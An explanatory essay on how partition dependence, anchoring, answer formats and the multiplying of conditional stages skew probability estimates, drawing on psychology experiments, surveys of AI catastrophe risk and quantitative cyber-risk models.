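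Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* describes one of the original experiments, in which 94 participants judged events about the weather, a college lacrosse league and the stock market. With the which-one wording, 49% of answers matched an equal split across all the days, teams or stocks, compared with 19% with the yes/no wording.

To test whether the which-one wording simply makes any event seem less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people whether the warmest day of the coming week would fall on a weekday or at the weekend. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so an equal split across days gives 71%, which is higher than 1/2. This time the which-one wording raised the probability, with an average answer of 72% compared with 61% for the yes/no wording.

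The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. In another experiment, 73 participants learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants. They read part of a recommendation letter that described one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking, though somewhat set in her ways. The median probability that K.T. would get an offer was 40% with the yes/no wording and 23% with the which-one wording.

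Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* extended the idea to the work of analysts, who usually collect probabilities by presenting a set of exclusive events and asking for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen found the effect with separate events and with continuous quantities, where the analyst has to choose the intervals.

Suppose a survey asks when an AI capability will arrive and offers three answers: by 2035, from 2036 to 2050, or after 2050. Splitting the probability equally among these answers gives "by 2035" a probability of 1/3. If the survey divides the period after 2050 into three intervals, an equal split gives "by 2035" only 1/5. The designer may have divided the later period just to collect more precise answers.

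### A formula for the pull of the layout

A simple formula describes someone who starts from equal shares and adjusts too little:

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w/n

Here "belief" is the probability the person would give if the layout had no effect, n is the number of branches, and w is the weight on the equal split, from 0 to 1. The person reports her belief exactly if w is 0, and ignores it and gives every branch 1/n if w is 1. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model of this kind, in which the judged probability combines the support for an event with a term for equal probabilities.

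Suppose a forecaster has to name the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. She believes that, if one happened, there is a 60% chance the cause would be loss of control, a 30% chance it would be misuse, and a 10% chance it would be something else. Let w be 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration.

With three branches, the equal-split term adds 0.3/3, or 10 percentage points, to each. Misuse gets 0.7 × 30% + 10%, or 31%. An analyst then replaces misuse with four narrower branches, making six in total. The equal-split term now adds 5 points to each branch, so the four misuse branches together get 20 points from it. The total for misuse becomes 0.7 × 30% + 20%, or 41%.

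| Layout | Loss of control | Misuse | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Three branches | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| Six branches, with misuse split into four | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Six branches, with loss of control split into four | 62% | 26% | 12% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, but her figure for misuse ranges from 26% to 41%, depending on which category the analyst split. The analyst might have split misuse for a good reason, such as having more data on it. Merging has the opposite effect, so combining the four misuse branches lowers their total from 41% back to 31%.

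The formula also produces some of the inconsistencies that support theory describes. In a yes/no question, n is 2, and the probabilities of yes and no add up to 100%. But if someone judges each of four exclusive causes in a separate yes/no question, the equal-split term adds w/2 to each of the four answers. If w is 0.3, they sum to 0.7 + 0.6, or 130%.

Rare events show that a single value of w can't describe every person and every question. Under the formula, no answer can be lower than w/n. With w at 0.3, even someone who believed a catastrophe was impossible would answer 15% to a yes/no question. Anyone who answers 1% must have a w of no more than 0.02 on that question, unless she started from something other than an even split.

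### Can equal shares explain the car experiment?

A lean toward equal shares doesn't completely explain the low answers for the catch-all branch. On the pruned trees the catch-all was one of four branches, so its equal share was 25%. A student who believed that 47% of failures belonged there, and leaned toward 25%, should have given an answer between 25% and 47%. But the mechanics and both groups of students gave less than 25%.

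The full-tree answers allow a stricter check because they limit w. Students gave mischief 5.1%, and the formula gives each of the seven branches at least w/7, so w was at most about 0.36. If the students who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief had the same beliefs and the same w, they should have given the catch-all at least 35%, but they gave it 14%. On these assumptions, leaning toward equal shares explains at most about a third of the shortfall. Given what Russo and Kolzow found, forgetting the missing causes is a natural explanation for much of the rest.

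Forgetting, in turn, does not explain all partition dependence. Fox and Clemen considered three earlier explanations of the car results and concluded that they could not fully account for partition dependence. These were easier recall of the events on the page, ambiguity about what the categories include, and "demand effects", in which participants give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Recall does not easily explain the answers to the Sunday questions, because people who read "any other day next week" have not forgotten the other days.

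Partition dependence is harder to separate from support theory. Asking which day will be hottest may bring the other six days to mind individually, and support theory predicts that unpacking the alternatives like this will make Sunday seem less likely. Support theory is also consistent with the answers to the weekday question, where the wording unpacks both sides. The two accounts differ in the exact numbers they predict. If people were weighing up impressions of each day, their answers should be scattered, but about half of the which-one answers in the original experiment matched the equal split.

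The which-one wording may have helped people to reason correctly about the weather, since someone who knows nothing about next week's weather should give Sunday about 1/7. The job question is a better test because participants had a favourable letter to consider. With the which-one wording, 28% of them answered exactly 10%, as though the letter were uninformative, compared with 6% for the yes/no wording. That answer may still be reasonable if nearly every applicant has a favourable letter.

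The two theories are compatible. The model in *Interior Additivity* uses support theory's "support" in place of belief and shifts the resulting probabilities toward an equal split among the branches.

### Does expertise protect against it?

Knowing the subject reduces the bias but does not remove it. In two of their five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the topic. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people with more domain knowledge were more accurate and less biased when judging pruned fault trees, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. The mechanics in the 1978 study also fit this pattern.

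In their fifth study, Fox and Clemen found the bias even among top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing questions like these. Knowing about probability is apparently not enough to prevent it.

If w measures how far a person falls back on ignorance, it should shrink as people learn about a topic and grow more confident in their knowledge. *Between ignorance and truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) examines learning, and Ding and Feldman describe it as a follow-up that explores the role of expertise and confidence. Confidence is a doubtful guide for AI catastrophe, however, because a specialist could grow more confident without any outcomes to test her judgment.

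### A larger replication

The four original experiments that Ding and Feldman repeated were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. Their replication was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. They recruited 603 Americans online and assigned each to the yes/no wording or the which-one wording for every question. They had to update some details. For instance, they replaced General Motors with IBM in the stock question because General Motors had left the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies.

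The last column of the table gives the value of w that would produce the observed difference if everyone adopted the partition their wording suggested.

| Event | Equal split: yes/no, which-one | Average answer: yes/no, which-one | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.08 |
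| IBM shares rise most of 30 stocks | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 0.47 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction, but they vary widely in size. The effect is clear for the Sunday, weekday and job questions. For the lacrosse league question, a statistical test comparing ranks found a difference, but one comparing averages did not. Neither test found a difference for the IBM question.

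The implied values of w probably understate how much people relied on an equal split of some kind, because people can use a different partition from the one the question's wording suggests. On the Sunday question, 34% of those who saw the yes/no wording still answered within five percentage points of 1/7, so they had apparently thought of the seven days for themselves.

Most of the effects were also smaller than in 2003. On the weekday question, the gap between the groups was about half a standard deviation, compared with nearly nine tenths in 2003. Only the job question produced an effect similar in size to the original.

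Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, and this verdict depends on a decision they made after seeing the results. They had planned to declare success if at least three of the four studies worked. One study contained the Sunday, lacrosse and IBM questions, and their plan had no rule for scoring a study that worked for only some questions. They decided that two out of three was enough, and they report this openly. If they had required all three, the replication would have counted as mixed under their own rules.

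The fourth study tested whether the effect carries over into choices. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $50 if IBM rose by more than any other stock in the index. In the original study, which used General Motors instead of IBM, 23% chose the gamble under the yes/no wording and 11% under the which-one wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect did not appear. The original researchers paid some participants according to their choices, while the replication paid everyone a fixed fee. That might have mattered, but it would not explain why the effect was also absent from the IBM probability question.

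Ding and Feldman suggest that partition dependence may be weaker in financial judgments than in everyday ones. Answering several similar questions may also have weakened the effect. People who answered the IBM probability question first gave an average of 21.9% with the yes/no wording and 13.9% with the which-one wording. Among those who had already answered another question, there was no detectable difference between the wordings. However, only one of two tests on the people who answered it first met the researchers' stricter threshold, and Ding and Feldman concluded that any influence of order was probably very small.

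Other research on choices is also mixed. Ding and Feldman describe a 2005 experiment in which people who took sweets from three bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls. A 2017 replication with children and adults found no reliable effect, but a later one by Li and Feldman did. Ding and Feldman also cite 2020 hiring experiments in which dividing job applicants by gender, nationality or university led people, including experienced recruiters, to choose applicants who varied more on that characteristic.

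The job question is probably the closest match to AI surveys, because forecasters have some relevant evidence but no formula for turning it into a probability. Changing the wording moved the average answer by about 12 percentage points. That figure does not carry over directly to AI catastrophe, because K.T.'s chances were near the middle of the scale and many estimates of AI catastrophe are near the bottom.

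### Do ranges avoid the problem?

A person who isn't sure which partition to use could give a range instead of a single number. On the Sunday question, "between 14% and 50%" would cover both equal splits. Someone who knew nothing could answer "between 0% and 100%" and avoid choosing a partition.

In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, and their ranges still depended on the partition. When the question suggested one partition but a different one was correct, some participants widened their ranges to include the probabilities implied by both. The paper concludes that ranges may be better than single numbers when people have conflicting or ambiguous information about how to divide the possibilities. A wide range in an AI survey could therefore mean that a forecaster has little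 evidence, or that she sees more than one reasonable way to draw the tree.

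## Do example figures, baselines and question wording move estimates of AI risk?

Example figures, baselines and question wording can change estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments, asked college graduates how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2% when they filled in a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they read examples of rare events and then completed the phrase "1 in X".

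Other effects are smaller or less certain. Surveys of AI researchers have produced inconsistent medians, but chance may explain some of the inconsistency. Experts who work with quantitative risk models see base rates, past cases and a baseline without AI. Any of these could anchor an estimate, although a careful expert should also learn from them.

### Anchors that carry no information

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic anchoring experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% for people whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

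The wheel obviously gave no information about the United Nations, so the result can't come from people treating its number as a hint. The two starting numbers were 55 points apart, and they moved the median estimates 20 points apart, a little over a third of that difference.

A starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and asked another group to estimate the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little.

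The same article describes a betting experiment that bears directly on risk models. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Most also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time.

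Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of a single event and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that every stage of a sequence occurs and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events does. A forecaster who has just given each of seven stages a 90% chance might therefore overestimate the chance of the whole chain if they estimate it directly. Multiplying the stage probabilities avoids this particular error.

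An AI survey can supply a starting number by quoting an earlier median, listing example probabilities, or asking about a related event first. Some questionnaires use a slider, whose starting position also supplies a number. A starting position of 50% is as arbitrary as the number from the wheel, and a respondent who drags the handle towards zero may stop too soon. This is a reasonable guess based on the laboratory results, not a measured effect on estimates of AI risk.

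### Percentages and odds

FRI's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, then surveyed people from that sample again using a different answer format.

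| Who answered, and in what format | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The new format lowered the graduates' median estimate by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for AI-caused extinction. By comparison, the specialists and the superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on AI-caused extinction.

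FRI changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so the survey can't show which change mattered more. People asked for a percentage may write 1% when they think "very unlikely", because anything lower needs a decimal point. The "1 in X" format avoids this problem. But the graduates who used it had also just read ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median answer made AI-caused extinction a third as likely as the newborn becoming president, and the examples may have suggested that extinction belonged among the rarest events.

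An experiment with four groups could distinguish between the two explanations. Two groups would give percentages and two would give odds, and within each pair one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see examples of everyday events. If rare examples lower people's estimates, people who see the chance of death by lightning written as 0.0003% should also give tiny answers. If the odds format lowers them, people who answer in odds should give low answers even when every example is fairly common.

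Some of the change could also be called learning. Many people have little feel for small probabilities, and the comparison with lightning may have shown them that 2% is a large probability. However, none of the examples were about AI. Someone who had a stable belief about AI and only needed help expressing it would not need to revise it by a factor of several hundred thousand.

Neither set of answers is clearly better than the other. At a constant rate, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean one extinction in more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. A 5% chance would mean one in about 1,500 years. Humans have already survived roughly 200 times that long, so 5% makes sense only if the danger is mostly new. People who worry about AI believe it is, and the historical record can't show whether they are right.

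The experiment did not include specialists. They may be harder to move, since many had settled views before the tournament, and superforecasters have more practice with small numbers. Even a much weaker effect would be important. The graduates' median for AI fell by nearly six powers of ten. If the specialists' median fell by a tenth as many powers of ten, it would go from 3% to about 0.8%, and if it fell by a third as many, it would go below 0.04%.

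Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a response to FRI's plans for further research, describes the work as measuring how reliably forecasters handle small probabilities and finding ways of asking that reduce the errors.

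A median can also hide differences in how people react to a new question format. According to titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. With a range that wide, a new format might leave some answers unchanged and move others by several powers of ten.

### A narrower question with a higher median

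In its 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5%. It asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to happen specifically because humans failed to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though the second question covers only some of the cases included in the first.

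Every catastrophe that fits the narrower question also fits the broader one, so the narrower question should not get a higher probability. One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

The difference could also be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and few choose anything in between. If 51 people in a group of 101 answer 5% and the other 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If one of those 51 people says 10% instead, the median doubles. The change from 5% to 10% could therefore come from a very small difference between the groups.

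AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods considers whether less worried researchers might have dropped out before reaching the extinction questions. On its most pessimistic assumptions, the true medians would lie at what now appear to be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, where the answers are still 5%. When this many people give the same answer, modest dropout doesn't change the median unless the median is near the edge of that group of answers, where it can jump.

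In the surveys, wording had a clearer effect on dates. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked separately about every occupation. Respondents gave much later dates for occupations, which surprised the researchers. An occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

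A respondent could still defend the difference. She might think a judge's job includes being accountable to the public, which a list of tasks would leave out. The two questions would then mean different things to her. The result shows that apparently similar milestones are not interchangeable in a forecast, but not that every respondent made a mistake.

### Wording that changes the event

Surveys should get different answers when they ask about different outcomes. FRI's tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. AI Impacts also asked about the permanent loss of human power. If AI permanently took control but left a billion people alive, that would count under the AI Impacts question but not under FRI's. A forecaster could therefore answer 1% to FRI's question and 10% to the AI Impacts question without contradiction.

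The size of a disagreement also depends on which event people are asked about. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Rodriguez and Harris report that specialists gave this a 20% probability by 2100 and superforecasters gave it 9%. The groups differ by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction.

The contrast was sharper in a later FRI project, which brought together 22 people, half of whom FRI called concerned and half sceptical, for discussions that took each of them perhaps 50 to 100 hours. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. FRI also asked both groups about the next 1,000 years, with a broader outcome that included cases where AI caused the population to fall by at least half and human wellbeing to fall sharply. For that question, the concerned group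 answered 40% and the sceptical group 30%.

The 250-fold gap shrank to almost nothing when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. Both sets of answers can be consistent, because these changes allow more ways for things to go wrong. The sceptics' answers suggest that they mainly doubted the timing. A survey that asked only about 2100 could easily have made it seem that they thought AI was safe.

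### Three named futures

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members to divide 100% among three descriptions of AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. On average, they gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The experts did not simply give each description 33%, but partition dependence could still have moved their answers part of the way towards that equal split.

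The descriptions of each future may also affect the estimates. In the "slow" future, AI can complete about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours in 2025, and can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option. FRI told them to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, but the description might still have shifted their sense of what slow progress looks like. Measuring this effect would require a second version of the question with an extra option, such as "little improvement since 2025".

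Another problem is that the percentages are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. FRI asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, because nobody can score a forecast of "moderate progress" unless someone judges the outcome.

Two panellists can both answer 60% for rapid progress and expect very different futures. One is sure that progress will be mixed and that 60% of the panel will call it rapid. The other sees a 60% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 40% chance that nobody will. The second panellist might also have answered 100%, since a unanimous vote for rapid progress is the single most likely result. FRI first published the average answers as the chances of each future, and later changed its report to describe them as shares of the panel.

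### What experts see in a quantitative model

Survey respondents give one number for a whole future, while experts working with a detailed risk model give many and receive more material before they answer. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, developed a method that is a useful example because they describe each step. They have tested it most thoroughly on cyberattacks.

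They first chose scenarios, combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possibilities. They then removed the implausible ones and favoured attacks with a historical record, along with some in which AI would be especially helpful. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks, but argue that it may be justified over the 12 months their models cover. An expert who joins afterwards estimates the remaining scenarios and may give little thought to those left out.

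Each scenario then becomes a model with four kinds of input: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The modellers first estimate every input for a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on historical frequencies and case studies. The added risk is the difference between this baseline and the estimate with AI.

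To estimate the effect of AI, the modellers take about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, a standard test of what AI systems can do. For each task, they ask experts to imagine a system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to the system could, for example, write the malware the attack needs. The experts answer in two Delphi rounds, with a group discussion in between. SaferAI also uses language models as simulated experts.

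| Stage | What the experts see | How it could pull their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the baseline | A proposed probability and the reasons for it | A reviewer may correct it too little |
| Estimates with AI | Base rates, incident reports and similar past cases | Estimates may stay too close to the record before AI |
| Five levels of ability | Benchmark tasks in order of difficulty | Experts may spread their answers evenly, or adjust each one from the last |
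| Second round | Other experts' first estimates | Answers may move towards the group for no good reason |

The right-hand column lists possibilities. Showing that they happen would require experiments that compare experts who saw different figures or different sets of tasks.

A small shift in the estimate for each step could have a large effect on the overall estimate. In this hypothetical attack, four steps must all succeed, and each has a 20% chance without AI. An expert believes that AI would raise each chance to 65%. If the baseline moves her answers a third of the way back towards 20%, which is about as strong as the wheel of fortune's effect, she says 50% for each step.

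| | Each step | All four steps | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 20% | 0.16% | – |
| What the expert believes | 65% | 17.9% | 112 times |
| What she says after the pull | 50% | 6.3% | 39 times |

Anchoring would reduce the estimated probability of a successful attack by almost two thirds. It could equally make an estimate too high, for example if a baseline came from a few unusually successful attacks.

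But a historical frequency, unlike a number on a wheel, is evidence. If criminal groups have succeeded at a step in one attempt out of five, an expert should not ignore that record, and she needs a reason to think AI would change it. Anchoring is a problem only if she moves less from that rate than her own reasons justify. We can't tell from her final answer whether she has done this, because a cautious expert and an anchored one could both say 50%.

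### Would an expert notice a wrong figure?

In a small check of this kind, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity specialist 12 baseline probabilities to review, with the reasons for each. They had falsified three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons to match. The specialist objected to all three.

The result is reassuring about gross errors, because he did not simply accept the modellers' false figures, even though they came with supporting arguments. But a figure can still influence someone who has noticed that it is wrong. In the wheel experiment, people first said that the number was too high or too low, and their estimates still moved towards it.

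A test of anchoring would give groups of similar specialists different starting figures, ask each specialist for a corrected estimate, and compare the results. Suppose one group starts from 10% and another from 60%, and every specialist rejects the figure they were given. If the first group settles on 25% and the second on 40%, the starting figures still influenced the estimates. A check with one reviewer can't reveal this difference.

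In the discussion between rounds, an expert may learn that four colleagues gave lower estimates. This is useful evidence if they know facts she doesn't, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if all five read the same case study and started from the same base rate. The method partly guards against this by collecting individual estimates before the discussion and having experienced forecasters question the experts' reasons.

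### Three factors or many steps

Modellers also choose how many questions to ask about a scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 method for assessing AI risk multiplies just three probabilities, those of capability, misuse and harm.

Murray and colleagues instead ask about each step in the sequence. They think narrow questions are often easier to answer and to connect to a benchmark, since a single broad question can require an expert to weigh several considerations together. But they also think experts who judge narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. If a historical record covers the result of several steps but not the steps themselves, they prefer not to split them.

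The number of questions can determine whether an estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the true probability of a scenario is 2.7%. If the scenario is split into steps of equal probability, each should be 30% with three steps, or about 67% with nine. Now suppose an expert's answers lean a fifth of the way towards 50%, as they might if she treats each yes/no question partly as a coin toss. With three steps, she gives 34% for each and the product is 3.9%, which is too high, while with nine steps she gives about 64% for each and the product is 1.7%, which is too low.

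The same habit pushes estimates from the two models in opposite directions, because the correct answers are below 50% in one model and above 50% in the other. These numbers are only an illustration, and they don't show that SaferAI's estimates are too low or that estimates from the three-factor formula are too high.

Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands that span powers of ten instead of precise percentages. Governments often use bands in risk assessment. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, plots categories of likelihood against categories of impact. Bands avoid false precision, but the scale itself could become an anchor. The middle of a six-band scale that runs from certainty down to 1 in a million is 1 in 1,000, while the middle of a percentage scale is 50%. An unsure respondent who picks something near the middle would therefore give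 very different answers on the two scales, which is one possible explanation for the change in FRI's survey.

Some effects of a model's structure are not psychological. To save time, Murray and colleagues don't estimate AI's effect on any step whose probability is already above 85% in the cyberattack baseline. AI could raise the probability of one such step by a factor of less than 1.18, but across four such steps the model could miss an increase by a factor of up to 1.9. They also set to zero the "leak" term, which normally allows for routes to success that a model leaves out. They describe this as a simplification, and it lowers the estimate if attackers have other routes.

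### When there is no baseline

A baseline without AI makes the most sense for misuse, since criminals attacked computers long before language models existed. Analysts can also use it to check their estimates. If they predict that AI will multiply the damage from some type of attack by ten and the recorded damage hardly changes, they have good reason to reconsider those estimates.

Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent baseline. An AI system can't escape human control in a world without AI. Experts who estimate this risk therefore have no record to keep their estimates from going too high or to correct a misleading first impression.

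The first figure respondents see may be someone else's estimate, such as the 3% from FRI's specialists or the 5% from AI Impacts. If published medians pull later answers towards them, new surveys could appear to confirm old ones without adding much independent evidence. The later answers would also reflect any effect the percentage format had on the original respondents.

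## Does multiplying many stages make AI catastrophe look too unlikely?

Multiplying many stages can make AI catastrophe look too unlikely, mainly when the stages share a cause and the forecaster treats them as independent. If the early stages happen, the later ones often become more likely, and an estimate that ignores this can be too low by a factor of five or more. Leaving out other routes to the catastrophe also lowers the estimate. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can raise or lower it.

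Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. As he described it in 2016, someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a small number. Critics dispute the name because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid and some good forecasters do it routinely.

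### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of candidates, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, for a total of 1.6%. Someone who knew nothing about the race and guessed 50% at each stage would get the same figure.

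By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and bettors on prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's numbers implied only a 25% chance of passing the two remaining stages. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable. But he argues that Silver probably pictured Trump as he was that August trying to collect delegates, even though a Trump who reached that stage would already have shown himself to be a much stronger candidate.

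Correcting that mistake would have raised Silver's estimate only from 1.6% to 4.6%, if he had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the market's 74% for the last two together. The market is also an imperfect standard, because traders in March knew about recent polls and delegate counts, not just that Trump had passed four stages.

Trump won the nomination, but we can learn little about a method from one surprise. Even if a forecaster's estimates are accurate, about one in fifty of the events given a 2% chance will happen. If someone had chosen Silver's forecast as a test in advance, Trump's win would have favoured a method that gave him a 25% chance over one that gave him 2% by about twelve to one. But anyone can make a method look bad by collecting its failures afterwards. Yudkowsky chose this forecast after Trump had started winning, and he says himself that it was too late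 to register a disagreement in advance.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Kaufman replied that two examples can't show whether multiplying stages usually helps or hurts. He pointed out that people often use the method to predict a "conversion funnel", such as the share of website visitors who buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the overall share. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

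These are useful counterexamples, but a company can usually measure how many customers complete each step and correct its estimates. Forecasters of AI catastrophe get no such feedback, so the errors Yudkowsky describes could persist in their work even if they are rare in sales forecasts.

### How a shared cause changes the product

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people multiply unconditional probabilities. Suppose a candidate must win six contests. Her support is equally likely to be lasting, which gives her a 90% chance of winning each contest, or a fad, which gives her a 30% chance of winning each. A forecaster asked about any one contest in isolation should say 60%, the average of 90% and 30%.

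Multiplying 60% by itself six times gives 4.7%. The correct answer is the average of the two possible products:

(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) / 2 = (0.5314 + 0.0007) / 2 = 0.266, or 26.6%

The first calculation is too low by a factor of almost six. Every victory makes lasting support more likely, so the forecaster should raise her estimate for the next contest.

| Contest | Chance that her support is lasting, given the wins so far | Correct probability of winning this contest |
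|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives 26.6%. The main reply to people who call the multiplication itself a fallacy is that the chain rule works here, and the mistake was to use 60% six times.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people who know the rule don't adjust far enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would. He gives no experimental evidence for this, but the effect could be large. If the forecaster moves each later estimate only halfway from 60% to its correct value, multiplying her estimates gives 12%, less than half the correct probability.

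Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows how hard the adjustment is. He listed the ways cryonics could fail, and a footnote said that each probability assumed none of the earlier failures had happened. His probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed. He also gave a low probability to the simulation of his brain being too expensive, because a society advanced enough to attempt it would probably have cheap and powerful computers. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to accuse him of ignoring conditional probabilities.

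A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that Kaufman had probably still adjusted too little. The commenter calculated that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If he did, something must have gone unexpectedly well, and perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also make most of the later failures less likely, including failure to develop a way to recover the information in a frozen brain. People cannot easily look for explanations like this at each of about 30 steps. Kaufman agrees that it is very hard to adjust for a surprise that has not happened, and considers this a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

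Conditioning on earlier stages can lower later probabilities as well as raise them. Suppose a catastrophe requires a serious AI accident and then a failure by governments to respond. A forecaster might give each event 50% on its own and multiply them to get 25%. But a serious accident would probably alarm governments. If it reduced their chance of failing to respond from 50% to 30%, the correct product would be 15%, and the forecaster's estimate would be too high.

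### Should a surprise increase trust in a rival?

A 2023 argument about AI forecasts extends the point about surprises. People usually estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe because somebody else thinks it is high. A sceptic who imagines that the first three stages have happened is imagining a world in which she was wrong three times and her rival was right. She should then trust the rival more about the fourth stage, even if she can't see why the rival was right. Similarly, a trader who lost money betting against the market on three shares would hesitate before betting against it on a fourth.

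Suppose the sceptic gives each of six stages a 30% probability, her rival gives each 90%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that her rival is right. Her own view alone gives a product of 0.07%. If she takes the weighted average of the two views at each stage, she gets 42% per stage and a product of about 0.5%. If she instead multiplies the stages under each view and then takes the weighted average of the two products, she gets 10.7%. This is higher because her trust in the rival should rise as stages occur, from 20% at the start to 43% after one stage, 69% after two and 87% after three, whereas averaging at each stage keeps it at 20%.

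Nearly all of the 10.7% comes from the rival's view, so the result depends mostly on how much she trusts her rival rather than on her estimates for the six stages. No rule of probability determines the 20% weight she gives that view.

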